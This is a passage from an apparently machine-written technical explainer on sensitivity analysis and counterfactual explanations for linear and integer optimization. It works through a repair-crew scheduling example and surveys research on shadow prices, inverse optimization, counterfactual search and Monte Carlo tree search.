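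Finding the price that gives the lowest upper limit is the *dual* of the original problem. No price can bring that limit below 106, because a relaxed plan worth 106 exists. When a linear problem has an optimal solution, the lowest upper limit always equals the value of the best relaxed plan, a result known as strong duality. The best price, 10 per hour, is the shadow price of the time limit.

At that price, the brackets are the jobs' *reduced costs*, or reduced values, since this problem maximizes. Each is the job's value minus the price of the hours it takes: 66 − 60 = +6 for A, zero for each office, and 32 − 40 = −8 for D. Solving the relaxation again confirms the figures for A and D: removing A lowers the best relaxed total by 6, to 100, and forcing in all of D lowers it by 8, to 98.

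### How far the prices hold

The shadow price of 10 per hour is valid for limits between 6 and 16 hours. Within that range, the relaxed plan finishes A and spends any extra time on the offices, which add 10 in value per hour. Below 6 hours, extra time goes to A at 11 per hour, and above 16 it goes to the school at 8. If the values changed instead of the limit, the relaxed plan would keep all of A until A's value fell below 60, and it would leave out D until D's value rose above 40.

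Shadow prices are very useful when a plan can include fractional quantities. Fellahi describes a factory that makes chairs and tables from 100 units of labor and 80 of material. The best plan earns 2,200, and the shadow prices are about 16.67 for labor and 6.67 for material. The price for material stays the same between 50 and 200 units, so a planner can work out without a solver that losing 20 units would reduce earnings by about 133. Solving the problem again with 60 units gives exactly that loss.

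A range applies when one number changes and the others stay fixed. The relaxed plan still puts A first if only A's value falls to 61, or if only B's value rises to 54. If both happen, B comes first, because its value per hour is then 10.80 and A's is only 10.17. Wendell (1985), in *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming*, handled simultaneous changes by calculating a single percentage. The same solution structure stays optimal as long as every chosen number is accurate to within that percentage, even if all of them are wrong at once.

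In the crew's original yes-or-no problem, repairing the two offices is still the better plan, by 99 to 98.98, if both offices are worth 1% less than estimated and the hospital and school 1% more. Larger errors could reverse the result. Few people could estimate the value of a repair that precisely, so an honest explanation would include the fact that the choice between these two plans is within the margin of error.

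### When there is more than one shadow price

Suppose the crew has exactly 16 hours. The relaxed plan does the hospital and both offices. A 17th hour would increase the plan's value by 8, because the crew would spend it at the school, but losing an hour would reduce the value by 10, because the crew would spend less time at an office. In the dual problem, every price from 8 to 10 gives the same limit of 166, and the solver reports only one of them. If it reports 10, a planner might pay 9 for another hour that is worth only 8.

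This is a case of *degeneracy*, which occurs when more constraints meet at a solution than are needed to determine it. *Shadow Prices and Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming under Degeneracy* (Gal, 1986) surveyed the problem and noted that the dual values may then not be the true shadow prices. *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (Koltai and Tatay, 2011) found that most linear programming software still gave misleading sensitivity information in such cases.

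Different solvers can also report different dual values for the same problem. Fellahi ran three solvers on AFIRO, a small standard test problem, and all of them found the same optimal value. For one constraint, however, HiGHS and Gurobi reported a dual value of −2.27, while CPLEX reported 0. All three answers were correct because the problem has several valid sets of dual values.

*Sensitivity analysis in linear programming* (Jansen, de Jong and colleagues, 1997) reviews the difficulties with standard software and describes three ways to do a complete analysis, one of which works directly with optimal values. The simplest version of that approach is to solve the problem again with slightly more of the resource and with slightly less. The relaxed problem has 16 hours, and its optimal value becomes 174 with 17 hours and 156 with 15. The agent can then report how much the optimal value would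 rise with an extra hour and how much it would fall with one fewer.

### What an hour is really worth to the crew

None of this helps much with the crew's actual yes-or-no problem. The table compares it with the relaxation.

| Hours | Best real plan | Real total | Gain from the last hour | Relaxed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | One office and the school | 82 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 | Both offices | 100 | 18 | 106 |
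| 11 | Hospital and one office | 116 | 16 | 116 |
| 12 | Hospital and one office | 116 | 0 | 126 |
| 13 | Hospital and one office | 116 | 0 | 136 |
| 14 | Both offices and the school | 132 | 16 | 146 |
| 15 | Hospital, one office and the school | 148 | 16 | 156 |
| 16 | Hospital and both offices | 166 | 18 | 166 |

Between 6 and 16 hours, the real total rises from 66 to 166. The shadow price of 10 per hour is therefore the correct average, but no individual hour adds 10. If overtime costs 12 per hour, the shadow price suggests it isn't worth buying, though an eleventh hour would leave the crew 4 better off. A second hour of overtime would add nothing.

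The reduced values are no better. The real plan leaves out the hospital (A), even though A looks secure with a reduced value of +6, since the relaxed plan does all of it. The school's value would have to rise by only 2, from 32 to 34, for a tie, because the hospital and the school would then be worth 100 together. Judging by the school's reduced value of −8, its value would have to rise to 40 before it mattered.

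Fellahi also gives an example in which adding capacity to a production line lowers the cost even though the line already has capacity to spare. A factory must assign five tasks to three lines, each with limited capacity, and the cheapest plan costs 43. In that plan, line A does one task and uses three of its six units. In a linear problem, extra capacity on line A would be worth nothing. Here, one more unit lets line A take a second task, which cuts the cost to 41. The relaxation gives a price of only 0.5 per unit for capacity on line A, compared with the actual saving of 2.

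An agent can misread the solver's output here. When Fellahi asked for the dual values of an integer problem, Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP raised an error, but HiGHS returned 0.0. An agent that took this for a shadow price would tell the dispatcher that extra overtime has no value.

### The total and the plan can respond differently

A decision's sensitivity to the data can mean how much the plan changes or how much the best total changes, and the two can be very different. Raising the hospital's value from 66 to 69 changes all four choices in the crew's plan, but the best total only rises from 100 to 101. Raising each office's value by 10 lifts the best total to 120 but doesn't change where the crew goes.

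Most of the classical theory concerns the best value of the objective. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the variables that make up the plan. When the costs in a linear problem change gradually, the best value changes gradually too, but the best plan can jump. In one of the paper's examples, a small change in a cost parameter moves the best value from −0.1 to 0, while the smallest amount of one activity across all optimal plans drops from 3 to 0.

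They prove that the jumps disappear if plans within any fixed distance of the best value, however small, also count as acceptable. This holds when the costs change, but it can fail when numbers in the constraints change, such as the hours a job takes. The proof also relies on blending two plans, which isn't possible with yes-or-no choices. Still, the advice works reasonably well for such choices. If the school's value rises by 3, "the two offices are best" stops being true, but "the two offices and the hospital with the school are within two points of each other" remains true.

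An explanation should therefore report how sensitive both the total and the decision are to errors in the data. A 5% error in the hospital's value would hardly affect the total. That may satisfy someone who cares only about the total, but the hospital's manager needs to know that the same error determines whether anyone comes.

### Solving again over a grid

For an integer problem, the most dependable method is still to change the data and solve again. Microsoft's OptiGuide does this for every what-if question that planners ask about the company's cloud supply chain, according to *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026). To cover a range of values, an agent can change one number in regular steps and solve at each step, as in the table of hours, or vary two numbers and solve every combination.

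Fellahi's Python library, pyoptexplain, automates much of this work. It accepts formulations from five modeling tools. It can list the binding constraints, report shadow prices and ranges, loosen a constraint step by step or remove it, shift a group of numbers by a few percent, and run a grid of scenarios. For an integer problem, it reports shadow prices only if the user asks for those of the relaxation. It reports ranges only for linear problems, and only with solvers that can supply them.

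In Fellahi's tests, keeping the solver ready between runs sped up large batches of what-if questions on linear problems by a factor of about eleven. It made almost no difference for integer problems, because the search itself took nearly all the time. If one run takes an hour, a grid of 25 scenarios takes about a day on the same machine.

A grid can also miss changes between its points. Someone who tried only 10, 12 and 16 hours would see the hospital enter the plan at 12 and still be there at 16, but miss that the crew skips it at 14. *Parametric* methods avoid this by finding the exact points where the solution changes. Suppose the school is worth v. With ten hours, the best plan that includes it is worth 66 + v and the best plan without it is worth 100, so the best plan changes at v = 34. For changes in the number of hours, these points can be read from the table that the dynamic-programming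 solver already builds. Larger problems can have too many change points to list.

### Reusing the proof

We can also learn something about a changed problem without solving it. In *Inference-Based Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed Integer/Linear Programming*, Dawande and Hooker (2000) derive a proof of optimality from the solver's search tree and ask which changes to the data leave that proof valid.

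The crew's proof values each hour at 10 in the case without A, and in the case with A it uses the fact that only the school still fits. If the school's value rises, the argument without A holds up to 40, the value of four hours. The argument with A holds up to 34, because beyond that 66 plus the school's value exceeds 100. The whole proof therefore holds for a rise of up to 2. The relaxation's figure of 8 matches the limit without A but does not account for the tighter limit with A.

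The proof also shows that the conclusion holds as long as the hospital job takes more than five hours, because neither office then fits beside it. This is worth telling the hospital's manager, who may know whether six hours was a cautious estimate.

The plan may still be the best one when a change breaks the proof. If the school took three hours instead of four, the argument without A would only show that no plan exceeds 102, but the two offices would remain optimal at 100. The bound of 102 still guarantees that switching plans can't gain more than 2.

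Schrage and Wolsey (1985), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Branch and Bound Integer Programming*, had already shown what information a solver should save during branch and bound to bound the solution of a slightly different problem later. Deza and colleagues extend this approach to changes in any of the data. Their method saves a set of prices for each case in the search tree. When the data change, it computes a new limit for each case from the new data and the saved prices, using the same kind of formula that gave the limit of 106 above. Together the cases cover every possible plan, whatever the data, so for a maximization problem the highest of these limits applies to the whole problem. The method also saves prices for cases with no feasible plan, because a case can become feasible later. For example, the hospital and an office don't fit into ten hours but do fit into eleven.

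These limits can also settle parts of the decision. If the limit on the value of every plan that includes the hospital is lower than the value of a plan the agent already has, no optimal plan includes the hospital.

Deza and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem, including auctions and power-plant scheduling. For changes to a single number, the limits were typically within a small fraction of a percent of the true optimum. A graphics processor computed each limit in well under a millisecond, at least 2,000 times faster than Gurobi could reach an equally good one. But the method must first run a basic form of branch and bound on the original problem, without the usual shortcuts, and this is slow. In 12 hours per problem, it finished only 68 of 250 power-plant schedules, and the researchers discarded the rest. So the method makes sense for an agent that solves nearly the same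 problem every day, but probably not for a single decision.

### Varying several numbers at once

All the calculations so far start from today's data and change one or two numbers. *Global* sensitivity analysis varies many inputs over their plausible ranges and measures how much of the resulting variation is due to each.

Suppose the crew may have 10 or 11 hours and the hospital's value may be 60 or 72, with all four combinations equally likely.

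| Hours | Hospital's value | Best plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | Both offices | 100 |
| 10 | 72 | Hospital and school | 104 |
| 11 | 60 | Hospital and one office | 110 |
| 11 | 72 | Hospital and one office | 122 |

The average total is 109 and the variance, the average squared distance from 109, is 69. With ten hours the average is 102 and with eleven it is 116. Each is 7 away from 109, so the hours by themselves account for a variance of 49, or 71% of the whole. The same calculation gives 16 for the hospital's value, or 23%. The remaining 4, about 6%, comes from the interaction between the two, because the hospital's value matters more when there is more time. In general, an input's share is:

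variance of the average total once that input is known ÷ variance of the total

Statisticians call this share a first-order Sobol' index. With many inputs, there are too many combinations to list, so the usual software estimates the shares from thousands of random samples, running the solver for each one.

The shares are quite different for the decision whether to go to the hospital. The crew stays away in only one of the four cases, when time is short and the value is low, so the hours account for a third of the variance, the hospital's value for a third, and their interaction for the last third. The 71% is a share of the variation in the total, so it doesn't show that the hospital's value hardly matters to the decision. The shares also depend on the ranges people choose. A wider range for the hospital's value would give it a larger share of the variation in the total.

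The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, can divide the difference between two days' totals among the inputs that changed. Suppose that last week the crew had 11 hours and the hospital was worth 72, for a total of 122. Today the crew has 10 hours and the hospital is worth 60, for a total of 100. Starting from today's inputs, an extra hour adds 10 to the total, and raising the hospital's value to 72 then adds 12. In the opposite order, raising the value adds 4 and the extra hour then adds 18. Averaging each input's contribution over both orders credits 14 of the 22 points to the hours and 8 to the hospital's value.

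The parts always add up to the whole difference, which makes the result easy to present. But 14 isn't what an hour is worth on either day, so using it as a price for overtime would be a mistake. An exact calculation also requires the best total for every combination of old and new inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. Fellahi cites a 2023 framework by Tsuchiya and Hamamoto that uses Shapley values to attribute scheduling decisions to constraints and parameters. Fellahi plans to add such attributions to pyoptexplain.

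Methods that solve each version of the data separately have a weakness, because every run assumes that the crew knows the numbers before it chooses. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (2003) warns that routine sensitivity analysis has shortcomings that run contrary to conventional wisdom, and the crew's problem gives a simple example. Suppose the hospital repair is equally likely to take five hours or six, and the crew will find out only by doing it. Solving with either six hours or the average of five and a half gives the two offices. Yet the crew could go to the hospital first, then do an office if there is time or the school if there isn't. That plan averages 107, compared with 100 for the two offices. Finding it requires a formulation that includes what the crew will learn and when.

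### Fitting a simple model to nearby solutions

Another way to summarize many runs is to fit a simple formula to them. LIME, a widely used method for explaining machine-learning models, samples inputs close to the case in question and fits a small model, often a linear one, to the outputs. The coefficients show roughly which inputs matter near that case. The same procedure works on a solver, including one that returns good solutions without proving them optimal.

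Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) point out in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* that separate formulas for the total and for each variable may be inconsistent with each other. Their example maximizes x₁ + x₂ subject to 4x₁ + 4.1x₂ ≤ 10, with both variables nonnegative, and treats the 4.1 as uncertain. Formulas fitted separately to a small number of samples predict about 0.45 for x₁ and 2.42 for x₂ at 4.1. That plan uses 11.7 units when only 10 are available, and it is far from the real solution, which uses only x₁. When the uncertain number is below 4, the best plan uses only x₂, and the fitted formulas mix the two plans.

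Their method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together. For each sample, it adds up three quantities:

prediction error + λ₁ × (predicted total − total of the predicted plan)² + λ₂ × amount by which the predicted plan breaks the constraints

It then chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum over all samples, giving more weight to samples close to the current data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much consistency counts compared with accuracy. The method encourages consistency but doesn't require it, because there may be no set of simple formulas that satisfies the constraints everywhere.

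Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with formulas fitted separately. On a shortest-path problem with one uncertain number, CLEMO reduced the mismatch between the predicted total and the predicted plan by 94% and the constraint violations by 61%, with almost no loss of accuracy. On 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each and 1,000 samples per problem, it reduced the mismatch by more than half and the violations by more than 99%, but its prediction error was 10% to 12% higher. Decision trees predicted the knapsack solutions more accurately than either kind of formula but were much less consistent.

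The gains were far smaller on a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, solved by a program that spends five seconds searching for good routes. The mismatch fell by only about 5% and the violations by 3%, though Otto and colleagues call the new explanation significantly more coherent.

The knapsack problems allowed fractions of items, so they were closer to the crew's relaxation than to its real problem. For yes-or-no choices, CLEMO fits a curve that gives the probability of a "yes". If only the hours vary, the curve can't both rise and fall as they increase. But the crew skips the hospital at 10 hours, goes at 11, skips it at 14 and goes again at 15. A fitted curve might correctly show that more time generally makes a hospital visit more likely, and still give the manager the wrong answer about a 14-hour day.

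## Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision

Sensitivity analysis starts with a change in the data and works out what happens to the plan. Someone who is unhappy with a plan often wants to start from the plan they would prefer and work back to the data. The hospital's manager would accept any plan that includes the generator, and wants to know what would have to be different for the solver to choose one. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the data that would lead the solver to choose such a plan.

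People often ask what would change a decision because they want to act on the answer. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog give the example of a supplier to the World Food Programme, which solves a linear optimization problem to find the cheapest basket of food that meets people's nutritional needs. If the basket includes none of her food, she may ask how far she would have to cut her price for the programme to buy from her. The answer can also help the programme, because she may then lower her price.

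### Saying what may change and what counts as small

A search for the smallest change requires three definitions. The *changeable data* are the numbers that may differ from today's, with limits on how far they can move. The *favoured set* contains every plan the questioner would accept, which for the hospital's manager means every plan with a = 1. The *distance* measures the size of a change, often as the sum of the absolute changes.

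Which change counts as smallest can depend on how distance is measured. The crew's solver could choose the hospital if job A were worth 68 instead of 66, or if the crew had 11 hours instead of 10. One hour is a smaller change than two points in raw numbers, but the change in value is smaller in percentage terms because the value rises by 3% and the hours by 10%. Both measures are reasonable, so an explanation that presents a change as the smallest should include the measure used.

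### Weak, strong and relative counterfactuals

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of counterfactual:

- A *weak* counterfactual is a change after which at least one optimal plan is in the favoured set.
- A *strong* counterfactual is a change after which every optimal plan is in the favoured set.
- A *relative* counterfactual is a change after which the favoured set contains a feasible plan that is good enough compared with the original optimum. The plan doesn't have to be optimal.

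Suppose only A's value can change. The best plan that includes the hospital pairs it with the school and is worth A's value plus 32. The best plan without the hospital is worth 100. Raising A's value to 68 produces a tie, so the crew may or may not go to the hospital, which makes 68 a weak counterfactual. Any value above 68 is a strong counterfactual because the crew is then certain to go there.

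If values must be whole numbers, the smallest strong change is to 69. If they can be fractions, there is no smallest strong change, because 68.1 works, as does 68.01, and so on, but 68 itself doesn't. A program can then only return a number slightly above 68.

For a relative counterfactual, someone has to choose what fraction of the original value is good enough. If the dispatcher will accept 98% of the original value, no change is needed, because the hospital and the school are already worth 98. The manager may find this the most useful answer, since the dispatcher could approve the visit today.

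But a relative counterfactual compares the favoured plan with the old optimum, so it may not change what the solver chooses. With 14 hours, the crew could do the hospital and an office, a plan worth 116 compared with the old optimum's 100. The solver would still leave the hospital out, because doing both offices and the school would then be worth 132.

Ties can make a weak counterfactual useless to the person asking. In the 11-hour problem, where offices B and C tie for the place beside the hospital, a weak counterfactual would show the people in C only that nothing had to change. Korikov's (2022) thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization*, makes the same point about a loan applicant who is told that she was as well qualified as the successful applicants but lost an arbitrary tie-break. A strong counterfactual would show the people in C that one extra point of value would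 have guaranteed the visit.

### A problem inside a problem

Write θ for the new data, θ̂ for today's data and δ for the distance between them. Finding the smallest weak counterfactual means choosing θ and a plan x to:

minimize δ(θ, θ̂)

subject to:

- x is an optimal plan for the data θ
- x is in the favoured set
- θ is within the permitted changes.

This is a *bilevel* (two-level) problem because the first condition contains another optimization problem. If only A's value v can change, the outer problem minimizes |v − 66|. The inner problem maximizes va + 50b + 50c + 32d within ten hours, and its solution must have a = 1. When several plans tie, x can be whichever one the questioner prefers, so the result is a weak counterfactual. A strong counterfactual requires every solution of the inner problem to be in the favoured set.

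Checking a proposed change is simpler than finding one. The agent enters the new data and solves the problem twice, once requiring the favoured plan and once forbidding it. The change is a weak counterfactual if the favoured plan scores at least as well as the best alternative, and a strong one if it scores better.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) points out that when only one limit can change, the agent can find the answer by checking candidates in order of their distance from the current limit. For the crew's hours, a limit of 9 fails and a limit of 11 succeeds.

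| Hours | Best total with the hospital | Best total without it | Does the crew go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66 | 50 | Yes |
| 9 | 66 | 82 | No |
| 10 | 98 | 100 | No |
| 11 | 116 | 100 | Yes |
| 14 | 116 | 132 | No |
| 15 | 148 | 132 | Yes |

The counterfactual shows only that the crew would have gone to the hospital if it had had 11 hours and nothing else had changed. Telling the manager that the crew needed at least 11 hours would be wrong, because the hospital drops out of the best plan again at 14 hours. It is also in the best plan for an eight-hour day, when only one job fits.

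### Several changes of the same size

If job lengths can change as well as the length of the day, and everything is in whole hours, several one-hour changes would each get the hospital job done.

| Change | New best plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has 11 hours | Hospital and either office | 116 |
| The hospital job takes 5 hours | Hospital and either office | 116 |
| One office job takes 4 hours | Hospital and that office | 116 |
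| One office job takes 6 hours | Hospital and the school | 98 |

A program that returns only one of these changes gives a correct answer, but the choice among them may be arbitrary. That choice matters a great deal to the manager, who might be able to shorten the hospital job by having parts ready but can't speed up work at an office.

The last change sends the crew to the hospital by making the original plan infeasible. The two office jobs fill the ten-hour day exactly, so if either took longer, the crew couldn't do both. If the data can include fractions of an hour, a delay of one minute is enough. This usefully shows that the plan has no slack, but saying that a delay at an office would have sent the crew to the hospital doesn't explain much about the decision.

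Engelhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a ten-item example where the solver had to meet a demand as cheaply as possible. For each of four rejected items, they calculated the smallest change in the items' weights that would bring it into every optimal plan. All four changes had the same total size, 44, and each only made the three items already chosen less useful, leaving the rejected item unchanged.

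### When only the objective can change

The smallest change is easy to calculate for one yes-or-no choice. Forcing A into the plan lowers the plan's total value by 2 points. Each point added to A's value adds a point to every plan that includes A and nothing to the others, so A's value has to rise by 2, from 66 to 68. Korikov proves that this works for any single yes-or-no choice if its own value is the only number that can change. An agent that has already calculated how much a foil lowers the total therefore has the weak counterfactual too.

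When a choice can take more than two whole-number values, such as the day a parcel arrives, Korikov finds the necessary change by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. In one example, a customer asks why her order will take two weeks instead of one. The answer is that it would have arrived within a week if she had paid $100 for express shipping instead of $30 for standard.

*Inverse optimization* handles cases where several values can change. In its simplest form, it starts with a complete plan and finds the objective closest to the original one that would make this plan optimal. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey the field, which also includes methods for inferring an objective from many observed decisions. The problem for a single plan is:

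minimize the distance between the new values and the original values

subject to: value of the wanted plan ≥ value of y, for every feasible plan y.

For a linear problem, duality replaces this long list of comparisons with a short set of equations. With a suitable distance measure, the inverse problem is then also linear. Integer problems have no comparably short replacement, and the list can be far too long to write out. A 2009 algorithm by Wang, which Chan and colleagues describe, uses *constraint generation*, adding comparisons only as they become necessary.

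Suppose all four values can change, and someone asks what would have sent the crew to office C and the school, a plan worth 82.

| Round | Plans that office C and the school must match | A smallest change that does this | Result of solving with the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No change | Both offices win, 100 to 82 |
| 2 | Both offices | Raise the school from 32 to 50 | Hospital and school win, 116 to 100 |
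| 3 | Both offices; hospital and school | Also raise office C from 50 to 66 | No plan beats office C and the school, at 116 |

The answer is a total change of 18 + 16 = 34. No smaller change works, because matching just the two plans in the last row already requires 34. The algorithm found this answer without writing out comparisons with the other feasible plans.

The foil scores only 18 points less than the chosen plan, but the values have to change by 34 for the optimizer to choose the foil instead. Raising the school's value also improves the plan that combines the school with the hospital, so office C's value has to rise as well.

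Most counterfactual questions don't specify a complete plan. "What would get the hospital done?" leaves the rest of the day open, so the program has to choose the plan as well as the values. The problem is then harder because it multiplies unknown values by unknown choices. It is easier to solve if the question fixes certain choices and only the values attached to those choices can change. All the plans that satisfy the request then gain or lose the same amount, so the best of them stays the best. Korikov's method finds that plan first and then applies ordinary inverse optimization to it.

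For more general questions, Korikov developed an algorithm called NCXplain, which adds comparisons in the same way but chooses a plan and new values together. The experiments used knapsack problems with 250 to 1,000 items and small scheduling problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per question. NCXplain answered most questions about problems with up to about 500 yes-or-no choices. On questions about why the solver hadn't taken at least 75% of a particular group of items, it finished 88% of cases with groups of 33 items and 60% with groups of 100. It spent at least 90% of its time finding candidate values rather than checking them.

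### Linear problems with changing constraints

A supplier in the food problem might change a product's price, which appears in the objective, or its nutritional content, which appears in the constraints. Kurtz and colleagues allow both kinds of change.

Relative counterfactuals are the easiest to find because the favoured plan only has to be feasible and good enough. The cost of a basket multiplies unknown prices by unknown amounts, which makes the problem harder, so the method replaces the price of each food with the spending on it as a variable. If a unit can cost anywhere from 40 to 60 cents, the spending in cents must be between 40 and 60 times the amount, which is a linear condition. Dividing the spending by the amount at the end gives the price.

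This works if amounts can't be negative and the numbers for one food can change independently of those for another. In tests on a standard library of problems, finding a relative counterfactual took about as long as solving the original problem when the distance measure kept the whole problem linear. In the two slowest groups, finding the counterfactual took about 11 seconds on average, compared with 8 for solving the original, and about 5 seconds, compared with 17.

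Finding weak or strong counterfactuals is NP-hard in general, even for linear problems, and so is finding the smallest conflict set. Kurtz and colleagues tried all three kinds of counterfactual on food data for Syria. In one example, a supplier who has run short of milk and wheat asks which price changes would lead to a basket without either.

| Kind of counterfactual | Price changes | Time |
|---|---|---|
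| Relative, at no more than today's cost | Wheat-soya blend down 22.4% | 0.2 seconds |
| Weak | Wheat up 19.3%, blend down 18.3% | 2.8 seconds |
| Strong | Wheat up 19.6%, blend down 18.3% | 566 seconds |

The relative answer guarantees that a basket without milk and wheat would cost no more than today's basket, but another basket might be cheaper still after the price cut, and the programme might buy that instead. When nutritional values could change too, finding the relative answer took 1.1 seconds, while the searches for weak and strong answers both reached the ten-minute limit without proving that they had found the smallest change.

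Some of the weak and strong calculations were also numerically unstable. Changing the solver's accuracy settings could produce a very different answer, and some answers failed the test for being counterfactuals. Kurtz and colleagues suspect that the cause is the missing endpoint, as with the values just above 68. An agent should therefore solve the problem again with the proposed change before reporting it.

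### Why integer problems are harder

Engelhardt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterfactual exists for an integer problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when only one constraint can change.

Σ₂ᵖ is a level of difficulty above the class NP. For a problem in NP, such as whether the crew can reach a total of 100, a suitable plan is enough proof. To prove that a counterfactual exists, you can show the new data and a plan, but someone must then confirm that no other plan is better, which is itself a hard problem. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with this extra check, and "complete" means that the counterfactual problem is among the hardest of them. If a widely held conjecture is true, even a machine that solved every integer problem instantly would not provide a fast way to find every counterfactual.

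This result applies to the hardest cases. Answering the question about A's value took one extra run of the solver, and answering the one about the crew's hours took only a few.

When the numbers in one constraint can change, the exact method of Engelhardt and colleagues considers the possible totals one at a time. For each total, it looks for the smallest change that rules out every better plan while allowing a favoured plan with that total. For the crew, a total of 98 requires a change that rules out the two offices, such as a longer office job. A total of 116 requires a change that lets the hospital and an office fit together. The method stops once it can prove that the remaining totals need changes at least as large as the smallest one found.

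The tests covered 960 questions about problems with 10 to 40 items, allowing changes of up to 5%. The method found the smallest change for 668 questions and proved for 250 that no change within that range would work. It reached the ten-hour limit on the other 42. The method could handle about 40 items at most, and some problems of that size took hours, although solvers usually solve a knapsack problem that large almost instantly.

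When a question had an answer, the weights had to change by 0.25% on average and never by more than 3%, so many of these decisions were very close. Nearly all the questions without an answer came from problems where an item's cost was largely unrelated to its weight. In the other problems, all the items offered similar value for their weight, so a tiny change was enough to swap one for another.

Larger problems are sometimes manageable if only a small part of the data can change. The researchers also asked how to divert the best route away from a particular stop in networks with 45 to 262 points. They found an answer for 22 of 44 networks, in 15 seconds on average.

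### A faster method that can miss the smallest change

*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) presents a method that gives up the guarantee of finding the smallest change to run faster. The method also allows several constraints to change at once.

The method relies on the fact that the smallest change to a constraint is just enough to make some plan feasible or infeasible. With 11 hours, for example, the hospital and an office just fit. The method first generates random changes to today's data and solves the problem twice for each one to check whether it is a counterfactual. It then builds a decision tree that separates the counterfactuals from the other changes, using questions such as "Would the hospital and office B fit?" Finally, it looks for the smallest change in each promising part of the tree and tries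 to move it closer to today's data.

Goerigk and colleagues compared this with the exact method on 159 of the earlier questions. Both methods found a counterfactual for 125 of them. For these, the median size of the change was 37 with the tree and 36 with the exact method. The median time was 21 seconds with the tree and 989 seconds with the exact method.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the tree method could use fractions while the exact method had to use whole numbers. The median also leaves out failures. For 13 questions, only the exact method found a counterfactual, and for two, only the faster methods did. When the tree method finds nothing, the agent can say that it found no suitable change, but not that none exists.

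The researchers also applied the method to choosing where to open facilities for 50 customers, with up to 50 possible sites. They knew of no other method that could answer these questions, so they had nothing to compare the results with.

### Advice that people can use

*Recourse* is what a person can do to get a different decision. The smallest change that would alter the decision often gives them none. In the food data, for a supplier who wants to sell 50% more maize, that change is to cut the price of maize by 1.1% and raise the price of wheat by 26.2%. She can't do this herself if someone else sells the wheat.

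The agent can restrict the changeable data to numbers that the questioner controls. Korikov notes that this can also protect other people's privacy, since a patient's waiting time may depend on the medical priority of everyone else on the list. The agent may also need to translate the numbers into terms the questioner can use. For example, telling a loan applicant that an income of $60,000 instead of $40,000 would have been enough is more useful than telling her that the bank expected to earn $50,000 in interest from her and needed $75,000.

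Restricting which numbers can change may leave no answer. In one of Korikov's experiments, each question specified new times for eight of ten jobs, and only the priorities of those eight jobs could change. For 16 of the 20 questions, no change to those priorities would have produced the requested schedule. The system should tell the person asking when this happens, because something other than the adjustable numbers must be preventing the result they want.

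Advice can also stop working when other data change. Suppose the hospital's manager persuades the dispatcher to raise A's value to 69. The crew then goes to the hospital on a ten-hour day, by 101 points to 100. If each office is worth one point more, the offices outscore the hospital again. They also outscore it on a nine-hour day, by 82 to 69, and on a 14-hour day, by 132 to 119.

Shortening the hospital job to five hours is a larger change in percentage terms, but it is much better advice. The job would then take no longer than an office job and be worth 16 more, so replacing an office with the hospital could improve any plan that has an office but no hospital. With the other data unchanged, the crew would go to the hospital on every day of five hours or more. To find advice like this, the agent can test several small changes while varying the rest of the data, and see which ones still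 alter the decision.

Each answer also assumes that nobody else acts on the answer they were given. If the hospital's value rises to 69 and the offices respond by getting theirs raised to 52, the offices win by 104 to 101. Kurtz and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals in negotiations and mention a plan for Boston's public schools that would have saved $12 million a year but changed start times at 85% of the schools. The city dropped it after strong opposition. A counterfactual might have given each school something specific to bargain over, but separate answers for so many schools could easily have conflicted.

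People may also change what they report instead of what they do. If the manager learns that a five-hour repair would get the crew to the hospital, the easiest response is to enter five hours for a job that still takes six. The solver then schedules the hospital and an office in a ten-hour day. If the crew does the hospital first, it runs out of time at the office. An unfinished job earns nothing, so the day is worth 66 instead of 100. An agent that gives this advice should ask what will make the repair shorter and compare the new figure with how long similar repairs have taken.

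## Explaining choices made by tree search and planning

The solvers discussed so far choose a whole plan at once, from data that stay fixed while the crew works. When conditions can change during the work, an agent may choose only its next action, after simulating what could follow. It usually can't prove that this action is best, and the action can look odd to anyone who doesn't know what the agent planned to do afterward.

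For example, in the earlier problem where the hospital repair is equally likely to take five hours or six, the crew's best plan starts at the hospital and averages 107, compared with 100 for the two offices. The hospital's value of 66 doesn't explain this choice, because it was also 66 when the repair was certain to take six hours and the two offices were the better plan. The crew starts at the hospital because it will then know how much time it has left when it chooses a second job.

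### How Monte Carlo tree search works

*Monte Carlo tree search* is a common way to make such choices. It builds a tree of possible futures, in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action or a chance event. Every node has a count of the simulations that have passed through it, called visits, and their average result. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the present situation, the program moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest score at each node.
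2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet, it adds a node.
3. *Rollout.* It continues from there to the end, often with random actions.
4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the record of every node it passed through.

For the crew, one simulation might select the hospital, sample a repair time of six hours, add a node for the state with four hours left, continue to the school, and record 98.

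The best-known selection score comes from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári:

score of an action = its average result + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the current node, n is the number of times the program has tried the action from that node, and c is an adjustable constant. The first part favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions with few visits. When time runs out, the program usually takes the most visited action, because an action with few visits can have a high average by luck.

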